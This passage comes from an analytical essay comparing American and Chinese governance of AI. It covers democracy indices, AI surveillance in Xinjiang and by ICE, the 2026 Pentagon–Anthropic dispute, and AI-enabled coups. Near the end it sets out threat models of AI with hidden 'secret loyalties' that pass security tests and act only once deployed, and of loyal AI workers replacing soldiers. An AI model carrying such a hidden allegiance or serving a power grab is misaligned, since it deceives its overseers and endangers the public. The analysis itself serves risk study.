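| Political rights (out of 40) | 32 | −2 |
| Civil liberties (out of 60) | 49 | 11 |

Between 2015 and 2025, the United States fell from 0.85 to 0.57 on V-Dem's index and from 90 to 81 on Freedom House's, according to Pew Research Center's *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America's democracy*. Most of the V-Dem decline came in 2025. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) calls it the largest one-year drop in American history, in data that go back to 1789. The score for how well Congress restrains the president fell from 0.86 to 0.61, the lowest in more than a century.

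China's scores were already low and had little room to fall. Its V-Dem liberal-democracy score has not changed substantially since 2015, while its Freedom House score has slipped from the mid-teens to nine. The American decline has closed about a third of the gap between the two countries on V-Dem's index, but on Freedom House's the gap has narrowed only from about 75 points a decade ago to 72.

Much of the disagreement comes from how each index treats the weakening of Congress. Freedom House deducted one point out of 100 for legislative paralysis and Trump's use of powers that belong to Congress. V-Dem measures the same developments with several indicators, which lower a score that makes up a large part of its index. V-Dem is probably the better guide to whether anyone can restrain an American president, while Freedom House is probably the better guide to most citizens' daily lives.

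Both depend on judgement, and using five experts instead of one won't remove a bias they share, as they might if they all read the same alarming news. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng have argued that facts anyone can count, such as how often governments lose elections, show much less worldwide decline in democracy than expert ratings do. In a commentary for the 2026 report, four of V-Dem's own principal investigators criticise the report's "inflated language" and inattention to uncertainty. They point out that 175 of 179 countries had no statistically significant change in their liberal-democracy score that year. But they accept the fall in the American score and call it "the big story".

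The American score could also be too high. V-Dem rates the conduct of elections only in election years, so the 2025 score still uses the 2024 ratings of how fairly American elections were run. The next edition will cover the midterm elections of November 2026.

China already scores zero on most of Freedom House's questions, so conditions there can get much worse without changing its score. A country that jails a few hundred dissidents and one that interns a million people can both get zero on the same question. Freedom House also leaves Tibet and Hong Kong out of China's total. Neither index counts the fall in poverty, which China's defenders would most want to include.

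Despite these problems, the gap between the United States and China remains large. V-Dem gives a range of 0.51 to 0.62 for the United States, and even the low end is more than ten times China's score. Other countries' experience suggests how much further the American score might fall. Hungary scored 0.32 in 2025, after 15 years under Viktor Orbán, who took more than four years to do the damage that Trump did in one. Turkey, after more than two decades under Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, scored 0.11, and Russia scored 0.06. So a country that still holds elections can fall close to China's level, but in those cases the decline took many years.

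### What does a record predict?

Arguments about the two governments often turn to much older events, such as slavery in the United States and China's Great Leap Forward, whose famine killed an estimated 15 million to 45 million people from 1959 to 1961.

Some people would give the Great Leap Forward less weight than slavery because Mao was trying to make China richer, whereas slaveholders set out to live off other people's labour. They argue that a well-meant disaster is weaker evidence about the future than deliberate exploitation, because governments make fewer mistakes as they gain knowledge and capacity. Others reply that good intentions did not help the people who starved, and that a government that caused enormous harm by accident may well do it again.

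Intentions help predict which kind of harm is likely to recur, but calling the famine an "accident" understates the government's responsibility. Local officials exaggerated their harvests because their superiors punished bad news, and the state then took grain that the villages needed. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policy in 1959, Mao purged him and continued it. Modern planners know far more about farming, but officials still have good reason to hide bad news. A reply in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* gives the CCP's suppression of information about the origins of Covid-19 as a recent example.

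The Chinese Communist Party can change course. It dropped its severe Covid lockdowns in December 2022, within weeks of protests against them, and it abandoned most of Mao's economic programme after his death. The one-child policy probably did less to limit population growth than people assume, because China's fertility rate fell from about six children per woman to fewer than three during the 1970s, before the policy began. But the policy does show that the government was willing to decide how many children people may have, and the forced sterilisations in Xinjiang suggest that it was still willing after the policy ended.

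Defenders of the United States cite the end of slavery as evidence that the country can correct itself. In the same LessWrong discussion, one of them observed that slaves built the White House and that a descendant of slaves later lived there as First Lady. The commenter also argued that the country's written ideals gave reformers a standard to hold it to. That is a real advantage, but the correction was extremely slow. Abolition came 89 years after independence and took a civil war, and Black southerners could not reliably vote for another century. This history offers little reassurance to anyone who expects AI to make governments secure within a few years.

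How much these events should count today depends on how quickly evidence loses relevance. One crude approach is to halve an event's weight every *h* years, so that something that ended *t* years ago keeps 2^(−*t*/*h*) of its original weight. With a half-life of 20 years, the Great Leap Forward keeps about 11% of its weight and American slavery less than 1%. With a half-life of 100 years, they keep about 64% and 33%. The choice of half-life is arbitrary, but the more recent event always keeps more of its weight. The abuses in Xinjiang and the American decline of 2025 keep nearly all of theirs with either half-life.

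The age of an abuse matters only as a rough guide to whether its causes are still present. Slavery no longer has a legal basis in the United States, apart from a constitutional exception for convicted criminals. The party that governed China during the famine still governs it, without elections or independent courts, and denies wrongdoing in Xinjiang. This continuity is a better reason than the dates to give China's older record more weight.

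A government's human-rights record depends partly on what it could get away with at the time. Judges, journalists and voters have stopped the American government from behaving worse at home, so its past good behaviour would be a poor guide to its future conduct if AI let a president ignore them. China's record is more direct evidence of what its leaders would do without such restraints.

The nearest American equivalent is the government's treatment of people whom those restraints didn't protect. It ran boarding schools to strip Native American children of their languages, much as China now does in Tibet, and a president apologised for them only in 2024. During the Second World War it interned about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them citizens, and the Supreme Court allowed it. The people most exposed today are non-citizens, who can't vote and can lose the right to stay in the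 country for what they say. The treatment of these groups is probably a better guide to how an American government would use AI on foreigners than the freedoms American citizens enjoy.

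## How does each government already use AI on its own population?

Both governments already use AI to watch and sort their own people. These systems are far weaker than transformative AI, but they are a first test of the premise that AI frees rulers from relying on human enforcers (A3).

### How AI makes repression cheaper

A government that wants to suppress dissent across a population has to collect information, combine the records on each person, decide whom to suspect and act against them. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, did nearly all of this by hand. In 1989 it had about 91,000 full-time staff for some 16 million people, roughly one for every 180. It also had a larger number of informants.

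Phones, cameras and electronic payments record people as they go about their day, which makes data about them easier to collect. Joining those records requires a shared identifier, such as an identity number, a phone or a face. With one, a computer can combine the files of ten million people almost as easily as those of ten thousand. Software can pick out suspects by applying fixed rules or looking for patterns, and a language model can read messages that once needed a human reader.

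These methods produce many false alarms. Suppose that 1,000 people in a population of 13 million are planning violence, and that a system catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It would flag about 131,000 people, of whom 900, or about one in 145, would be planning violence. A government that has to prove guilt in court could use such a list only for leads, but one willing to detain people on suspicion could act on all of it, so it doesn't need very accurate AI.

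Acting on a flag is usually the part of surveillance that takes the most labour, because officers have to make arrests and guard prisoners. But some punishments need hardly anyone to carry them out, so a government might be able to stop a demonstration with very few people. In June 2022, officials in the Chinese city of Zhengzhou turned the Covid health codes of 1,317 bank customers red, which barred them from trains and public buildings. Many of the customers had lost access to their savings and wanted to protest. The scheme caused an outcry, and the city punished five officials.

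### The police platform in Xinjiang

The best-documented system of this kind is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which police in Xinjiang used during the mass internment of Uyghurs. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) analyses a November 2017 copy of the phone app that connected officials to the platform. Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse-engineered the app. The researchers had no password and couldn't see the central system, so they learned much more about what officials had to do than about how the system selected suspects.

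The platform used data from cameras, checkpoints and devices that detect nearby phones and computers, as well as records of electricity use, petrol purchases and parcel deliveries. Officials added other details from home visits, including each person's blood type and the colour of their car. The platform linked all of this to the person's national identity number.

The app listed 36 types of people for special attention. They included people who had collected money for mosques "with enthusiasm", seldom used their front door, had given up their smartphone or had more children than the law allowed. It also treated 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp. A relative's new phone number could be enough to prompt an investigation.

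When the platform flagged someone, it sent an official a "mission" to question them, sometimes check their phone, and report whether the police should investigate further. One woman living abroad told Human Rights Watch that officials had found WhatsApp on her husband's phone. He explained that it came installed on the phone, and she sent a receipt as proof, but officials took him to a camp soon afterwards. According to a police bulletin leaked in 2019, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017, and the authorities sent 15,683 of them to the camps.

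Among people who stayed out of the camps, some could not leave their home district and others could not enter public places. Mao's government had controlled movement by tying nearly everyone to the place where they were registered, which would cripple a modern economy. Human Rights Watch points out that the platform let the authorities restrict selected people while most workers could still travel to their jobs.

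All this still took many people. From 2014 the authorities sent 200,000 officials and employees of state bodies to visit and monitor households, and one official complained that colleagues' eyes were red with tiredness from keeping up with the work the platform created. Human Rights Watch doubted that the authorities could sustain so much work unless they automated more of it.

The app also helped to control those officials. It logged their locations when they submitted information and scored them on the tasks they completed. The wider campaign detained officials whom the authorities thought disloyal. So a government can use software to make human enforcers more obedient well before it can replace them, a point missing from A3.

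If AI could do the interviews, read the phones and check people's stories, Xinjiang's methods could spread to places where the state can't spare so many staff. With fewer staff involved, fewer people could warn a neighbour or leak a document, and much of what outsiders know about the camps came from leaks. The state would still need people to make arrests and guard prisoners, unless robots could do that too.

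The platform's technology was crude. Much of it seemed to follow simple rules, such as investigating any driver who was not the car's registered owner. Officials could record that a missing person had left Xinjiang, which suggests that the platform wasn't connected to its counterparts in other provinces. The authorities didn't need better AI to intern so many people, because no court would stop them.

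### Censorship and policing with language models

The Chinese government has long paid people to read what others post online. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) reports that tens of thousands of people work in public opinion monitoring and that they struggled to keep up. Keyword filters are faster, but people get around them with puns and allusions. A language model can judge what a post means even if it contains no forbidden word.

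A dataset that leaked in 2025 shows what such a model might look for. It contained 133,000 pieces of content, along with prompts for a language model to sort them into 38 categories and rank their sensitivity. TechCrunch's *Leaked data exposes a Chinese AI censorship machine* describes examples including a complaint about rural poverty and a plea for help against police who were extorting money from business owners. A government without elections most needs to hear complaints like these. But nobody has established where the dataset came from, and it doesn't show how widely anyone used the model.

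Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *The party's AI*, report that Chinese authorities also use AI to predict demonstrations and monitor the moods of prison inmates. They work for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank that receives much of its money from the Australian government and has also taken American government money. The Human Rights Foundation, which campaigns against dictatorships, supported the study too (*HRF-Sponsored Research on AI and China Featured in The Washington Post*, 2025). This backing is a reason to want independent confirmation, particularly of how well the predictions work, since tools sold to police may not work as advertised.

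Fergus Ryan, the study's lead author, went further in a CIVICUS interview, *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026). As the title suggests, he thinks the government now uses AI both to delete what people write and to distort their sense of what is true.

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had banned a user, apparently connected to a Chinese government body, who had asked ChatGPT to help write a proposal for a system that would compare travel bookings with police records to warn of "high-risk" Uyghurs. OpenAI could not tell whether anyone had built the system.

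*'AI safety' needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse* (2025), an article in The Strategist by researchers at an Australian institute, criticizes American technology companies for usually defining safety too narrowly to include abuse by governments.

### Does buying AI reduce protest?

The best quantitative evidence comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), which tested whether Chinese police buy facial recognition in response to unrest, whether the technology then reduces unrest, and whether the contracts help the companies that win them.

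"AI-tocracy" draws on 9,267 protests, public demands and political threats in China between 2014 and 2020, taken from GDELT, a database that extracts events from news reports. It also searches nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for purchases from 7,837 facial-recognition companies, and finds about 28,000 by police and other security bodies. It uses official software registrations to track what each company later produced.

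Their first model compares each prefecture, an administrative area usually centred on a city, with itself over time:

AI purchases next quarter = *β* × unrest this quarter + prefecture effect + quarter effect + controls + error

The prefecture effect removes lasting differences between places, the quarter effect removes anything that affected the whole country at once, and the controls account for income, population and government revenue. The estimate of *β* was about 0.20, meaning that when unrest rose by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation), police purchases of facial recognition rose by 0.20 standard deviations. Most of the increase came in the quarter after the unrest.

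Some other local change might have caused both the unrest and the purchases, so the researchers also used the weather. On days when people were protesting elsewhere in China, conditions such as thunder and rain helped predict whether a prefecture would have unrest too. The weather presumably doesn't directly affect police budgets, so purchases that follow weather-driven unrest are probably a response to the unrest. This method gave a larger estimate of 0.35 to 0.38, but the result depends on how the data are randomly divided. Across 100 divisions, the median estimate was 0.24.

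The effect on later unrest is harder to measure, because police buy more AI where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore asked whether weather that normally encourages unrest had less effect in places that had already bought more AI. Their main estimate was:

effect of favourable weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × *S*

Here *S* is the amount of facial recognition that local police had already bought, measured in standard deviations above the average. One extra standard deviation cut the effect of the weather by a quarter. The reduction was more than half where police had also bought high-resolution cameras, but cameras alone had no effect. Facial recognition bought by bodies such as schools, hospitals and banks had no clear effect, which suggests that the result isn't simply due to local governments being well run or technically advanced.

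Police also hired fewer people in the year after buying the technology, and a larger share of new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is the most direct evidence for A3, though police replaced only some patrol officers and still needed people to interpret the results.

The companies benefited as well. In the two years after winning its first police contract in an area with recent unrest, a company produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. About five of these were for commercial customers. The companies also became more likely to sell abroad, and those that won no contracts did not seem to suffer. Police contracts can give companies access to huge collections of images of faces, which help them improve other products. Repression might therefore strengthen China's AI industry, which might in turn make repression easier.

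The evidence for the effect on protest is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The main estimate is significant only at the 10% level, meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least that strong up to one time in ten. It is significant at the stricter 5% level in the versions that adjust for population. Police also did not buy AI at random, so places that bought more may have changed in other ways that the tests missed.

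GDELT also counts only unrest that reached the news. If police who bought AI also became better at keeping protests out of the news, the results would look the same as if there had been fewer protests. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors have generally allowed reports of local unrest, and that the results were similar for events of differing sensitivity. These points reduce the problem but don't remove it.

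The findings about companies also have limitations. The algorithm that sorted software by type of customer was right only 72% of the time, and counting products shows little about their quality. In one version of the test, the advantage of police contracts over other government contracts became too uncertain to distinguish from zero after the researchers adjusted for company size and contract value. The advantage remained when they used weather to predict the unrest.

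The study also cannot show how facial recognition reduced protest. It may have led to arrests or frightened people into staying at home, which are very different harms. The main analysis excludes provincial government contracts, which make up almost 40% of police AI contracts in Xinjiang, where repression was worst. The data end before language models became widespread, and the study includes no democratic country for comparison. Beraja and colleagues say that AI was not yet the main source of China's political stability.

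### What American agencies do

The closest American equivalent is the system that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses to find people it wants to deport. In April 2025, ICE agreed to pay Palantir $30 million for ImmigrationOS, software that helps it choose whom to deport and track who has left. Another Palantir tool, ELITE, shows possible targets on a map, with a file on each person and a score for how likely their address is to be correct.

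Agents also carry Mobile Fortify, an app that compares a person's face with government photographs. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, said ICE officials had told the committee that an agent could trust a match over a birth certificate. In one Oregon case, the app gave two different names for the same woman.

Much of the data came from agencies that had collected it for other reasons. The tax authority gave ICE the addresses of about 47,000 people in August 2025. In November a federal judge blocked further sharing because it probably broke the law on tax confidentiality, but ICE already had those addresses. Another judge stopped ICE from using records from Medicaid, the public health programme, in 20 states, but in December he let it have basic details such as addresses.

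ICE more than doubled its officers and agents in 2025, from about 10,000 to 22,000 by its own count. For now, it is using these AI tools to help a growing force find more people rather than to get by with fewer staff.

American agencies can also buy information that they would otherwise need a judge's permission to collect. The Fourth Amendment to the Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of someone's location records from a phone company. But phone apps may sell location data to brokers, and government lawyers have argued that *Carpenter* doesn't apply to data that anyone can buy. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to close this gap, but the Senate did not.

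In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that ICE and two other agencies had broken privacy rules when they used purchased location data. One official had used the data to track colleagues. ICE said it had stopped using such data, then bought access to a similar product in 2025. AI makes these purchases more dangerous because agencies can use it to study the movements of millions of people, which they previously lacked the analysts to do. Mass surveillance of Americans was one of the issues in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026.

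The US government's monitoring of foreign students most resembles Chinese practice because it examines their opinions. In March 2025 the State Department began a programme called "Catch and Revoke", which reportedly used AI to search the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders for signs of support for Hamas. Since June 2025, applicants for student visas have had to make their accounts public so that officials can read them.

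Human staff and private activists mattered at least as much as AI. A trial in July 2025 revealed that ICE analysts had received a list of more than 5,000 people involved in campus protests. Most of the names came from Canary Mission, a website that names critics of Israel. The analysts wrote reports on a small fraction of the people listed. In September the judge, William Young, ruled that foreigners lawfully in the United States have the same freedom of speech as citizens, and that the administration had violated it by targeting people for deportation over their political views. The government disputed the ruling, and the remedy he ordered in January 2026 mainly protected members of the academic associations that had sued.

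### Is the difference only one of degree?

People who regard the two countries as equally bad can point to their use of much the same technology. Both governments merge records that people gave them for other purposes, use faces and phones to find people, and draw on household bills. Researchers at Georgetown University found in 2022 that ICE could find three in four American adults through utility records and had access to the driving-licence data of about as many. The number of people each government could look up is therefore a poor measure of how the two differ.

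The purposes differ more, though they overlap. Most countries deport people who have no right to stay, and most of ICE's tools serve that aim. Human Rights Watch found that many, and perhaps most, of the behaviours flagged in Xinjiang had no clear connection to terrorism, the official reason for the platform. The search of students' accounts is harder to defend because the government was looking for lawful opinions. It resembles Chinese political policing on a much smaller scale.

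Outsiders learned about parts of both systems from contracts and leaks. Beraja and colleagues could do their study because China's finance ministry kept a database of police purchases, while the public first heard of Mobile Fortify from leaked emails. The American government secretly collected records of most Americans' phone calls for years before Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed it in 2013. An appeals court then ruled the programme unlawful, and Congress ended it in 2015. No Chinese court or legislature has taken similar action against the Xinjiang platform, though Human Rights Watch thinks much of the platform's surveillance breaks Chinese law.

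The two governments differ in kind, not just in degree, in the legal remedies they allow. Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish student in Massachusetts, was detained for six weeks in 2025 after co-writing an article about Israel and Gaza in her university newspaper. A judge ordered her release, and she could talk to the press about it. The man with WhatsApp on his phone had no right to a lawyer and no independent court to appeal to, and as far as Human Rights Watch could tell, he was still in a camp when it published its report about two years later.

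The difference is smaller for people the American government can remove quickly, such as the Venezuelans it sent to El Salvador. Their protection depended on a lawyer reaching a court before the plane left, and software that shortens the time between identifying and deporting someone gives lawyers less time to do so.

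## Who would control advanced AI inside each country?

Several different people or institutions in each country could decide what an AI system may do, although the terms "American AI" and "Chinese AI" suggest a single owner. In the United States, the decision might fall to the president, an agency such as the Pentagon, the chief executive of the company that trained the model, members of Congress, or a judge who blocks an order. In China, it might fall to Xi Jinping, other party leaders, a ministry or security service, or a founder such as DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng.

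An American president can't fire a federal judge or a senator, and has no ordinary power to remove the head of a private company. In China, the courts answer to the party, so no judge can stop the authorities from detaining an executive. Chinese officials and companies still disagree, as they did over buying Nvidia's chips, but the party leadership can settle any dispute it cares enough about.

### How Beijing controls its companies

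The CCP's constitution calls for a party cell in any organisation with three or more party members, and company law requires businesses to accommodate it. In state-owned companies, the party committee considers major decisions before the board does. In private companies, a cell may do little more than organise lectures, so its existence is weak evidence that the party runs the business.

Chinese law gives the state more direct powers. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organisations and citizens to assist state intelligence work, and the Data Security Law of 2021 requires companies to hand over data that security agencies need. American companies also receive compulsory and sometimes secret demands, but they can contest them before a judge. That right doesn't guarantee much protection, and Yahoo lost when it challenged one such demand in a secret court in 2008.

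Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI that could influence Chinese public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. The rules mostly concern what chatbots may say, but they also let the regulator delay a launch. They exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public, so they might not cover a powerful system that a laboratory uses only internally.

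The state also buys small stakes that carry unusual rights. In 2021 a company owned by state bodies, including a fund backed by the internet regulator, bought a 1% stake in ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors.

The Chinese government has shown that it will go to great lengths to control private companies. In October 2020, Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised financial regulators in a speech. Within days, regulators stopped the stock-market listing of his payments company, Ant Group, which would have raised at least $34 billion. They later fined Alibaba $2.8 billion, and Ma largely withdrew from public life. Officials also investigated the ride-hailing company Didi days after it listed in New York, and banned companies from making a profit by tutoring children in school subjects.

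Some of this was ordinary regulation, since Western governments also worry about monopolies and personal data. But the campaign is good evidence that the party can control billionaires (C3). It also frightened investors, and in February 2025 Xi invited Ma and other founders to a televised meeting to encourage private business. The party can punish any one of these companies, but it still needs them to build things.

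### What Washington can do

The US government most often influences companies through its own spending, because it can refuse to buy from those that won't accept its terms. It also has emergency powers under the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president make companies put defence orders ahead of other orders. President Biden used the act in a 2023 executive order to make AI developers report their largest training runs, and President Trump revoked that executive order in 2025. No court has decided whether the act could force a company to supply something it doesn't sell, such as a model without its usual restrictions.

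Export rules let US officials decide which chips a company may sell abroad, and the Trump administration has charged for permission. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China. The same month, the government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, though without a board seat. These arrangements depend more on bargaining with the president than on general rules, so they look a little more like the Chinese government's dealings with companies.

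Outright nationalisation would be harder. When President Truman seized steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court made him return them because Congress hadn't authorised the seizure. Congress could authorise the seizure of AI companies, but the Constitution would require fair compensation, and investors reportedly value Anthropic alone at more than $900 billion. A president who could get what he wanted through contracts and threats would have little reason to pay that much.

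### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for top-secret work, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes what happened next.

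Anthropic's terms let the Pentagon use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons can kill without a person deciding to. These limits were only contractual. Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing either limit.

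In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of its AI model, Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal decisions and surveillance. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to be trusted with lethal decisions, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

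Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said no supplier could have a veto. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it did not, he would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats contradict each other, because the first implies that Claude endangers national security and the second implies that Claude is essential to it.

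Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help with the transition. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. The Treasury, the State Department and others began cutting ties with the company within days. Thubron's *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon* describes Anthropic as reportedly the first American company to receive this kind of label, which is more commonly associated with foreign adversaries.

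The Pentagon's written justification was a four-page memo dated 2 March, three days after the announcements, by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations. He warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of a war, and complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Yet on 4 March he emailed Amodei about a draft contract, saying they were "very close". By April, officials were discussing how the government could use Mythos, Anthropic's newest model.

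The Pentagon says it never wanted to do what Anthropic feared. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. But agencies can lawfully buy Americans' location data in bulk, so a promise to obey the law would still permit some of the surveillance that worried Amodei.

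### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. The law at issue in California covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national-security system. Lin ruled on 27 August that Anthropic was not an adversary in this sense. The company can't access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it, and a new version has to pass tests before the military uses it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

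Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had given the company no proper chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to ban contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. Her judgment made permanent a temporary order that had blocked the measures since March, as National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) explains.

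The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. The 2018 law it applied covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Judge Gregory Katsas held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, whatever the motive. He also found no retaliation, because the Pentagon had kept doing business with Anthropic through years of the company's public advocacy and broke with it over a contract.

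Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the law was aimed at hostile or deceptive conduct, and that the majority's reading would let the government blacklist any supplier that enforced a lawful limit the government disliked. The National Law Review article warns that even the ability to send software updates might now qualify.

The evidence on motive gives both courts some support. Hegseth made his threat over contract terms two days before Amodei's public refusal, which fits Katsas's account. But a customer unhappy with a contract can end it, and the ban on unrelated business and Michael's complaint about the press are much easier to explain as punishment. The courts were also judging somewhat different acts. Lin was reviewing the sweeping announcements by Trump and Hegseth, while Katsas was reviewing a narrower exclusion from Pentagon work.

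Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the court to grant the request, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The Pentagon's exclusion remains in force in the meantime.

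### How much did refusing achieve?

Anthropic defied the president and survived. It says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*, but its reported valuation rose sharply. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists about 15 outside briefs filed in support of Anthropic in April, from groups including 149 former judges, former military leaders and employees of competitors OpenAI and Google. Jack Ma had no independent judge who could rule that the Chinese government had retaliated against him.

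The refusal did much less to limit the Pentagon. Texas Public Radio's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that OpenAI made its own deal within hours of the ban. Amodei told his staff that the safeguards in that deal were "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge of a rival's contract. As long as another company will supply a comparable model, one company's refusal affects who gets the contract more than it affects what the government can do. Anthropic's limit on surveillance also protected only Americans.

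It isn't obvious that a company should have this power. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, filed the only outside brief supporting the government. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that the military can't plan properly if a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses. Michael claimed in a court declaration that Anthropic had wanted the Pentagon to call it in real time for any exception to its limits. If that is accurate, Thayer's worry is reasonable. Voters also can't remove Amodei if they disagree with him. Congress could settle the matter by writing the limits into law, so that the public wouldn't have to trust either Hegseth or Amodei to set them.

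The courts may also become a weaker check as AI improves. At the appeal hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", and she and Katsas suggested that its unpredictability helped justify the Pentagon's decision, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If judges defer to the government because AI is hard to understand, they will presumably defer more as AI becomes harder to understand.

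Courts are also slow. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade while human institutions kept working at roughly their present pace. Lin's final judgment came six months after the ban, which is long enough for five years of technological change at ten times the normal speed. Her temporary order came within weeks, which is more encouraging, but it didn't bind the court in Washington.

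### The White House accord

Four days after losing in Washington, Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Under the accord, each company is to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee them. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump would choose someone to supervise the arrangement. On 4 October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force".

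The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". External auditors could still be useful if they publish what they find. But the accord does not limit the president, who was the other party to the dispute over Claude, and its overseer answers to him. A company that depends on federal contracts and export licences may also find it hard to ignore a request from a president who has shown that he will punish a refusal.

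### How a small group could seize power

The dispute over Claude was about what a government may do with AI. A worse possibility is that a few people use AI to take over the government. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar analysed this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Their argument resembles the one about human enforcers (A3): advanced AI could let a tiny group, or even one person, seize power without winning over soldiers and officials, even in an established democracy. They identify three risk factors:

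- Loyal AI workers: a leader replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey that leader alone.
- Secret loyalties: the people who build an AI system train it to serve them while appearing to serve everyone else. It might pass every security test and act only after the army had deployed it.
- Exclusive access: a few people keep for themselves AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy, persuasion or designing weapons.

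American soldiers swear to defend the Constitution, and the United States could lose much of that protection if AI workers loyal to the administration replaced people. Under a contract for "all lawful uses", the administration's own lawyers would usually be the first to decide what was lawful, and an AI system trained to accept their answer would follow any order they approved.

China's army already swears loyalty to the party, but Xi doesn't seem to trust its commanders. The party expelled He Weidong, one of its two top generals, in October 2025, and the authorities put the other, Zhang Youxia, under investigation three months later. Machines that obeyed Xi personally would be useful to him because he could depend less on the party elite as well as the public. A coup in the United States would do more damage because the country has more checks on power to lose, but a country at risk of dictatorship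 is still better off than one already under it.

Michael's complaint that Claude might contain "hidden biases or backdoors" is, in its serious form, a worry about secret loyalties. Lin found nothing in the record to support it in Anthropic's case, but the same worry applies to every company that supplies AI to an army, including those that accepted the Pentagon's terms. In China, the state's access to companies would make it harder for a founder to hide a secret loyalty from the party, but easier for the party, or a faction within it, to demand one. No outside auditor could then expose it.

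China may currently do better than the United States at limiting exclusive access to advanced AI. Chinese companies release many of their best models with open weights, which reduces the companies' advantage over outsiders. Anthropic briefed senior American officials on Mythos before making it available outside the company, then offered it for defensive cybersecurity work. That is a sensible precaution against criminal hackers, but it also gives a few executives and officials a head start with a powerful tool. China's advantage here is fragile because its government could stop open releases at any time.

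Davidson and his co-authors recommend that developers audit their models for secret loyalties and that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that democracies should share data centres and chip production among themselves, and that many parties should keep access to the best AI. The Pentagon's ban was a step in the wrong direction because it removed one supplier for insisting on limits, though several others remain.

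### Is private ownership a check on the state?

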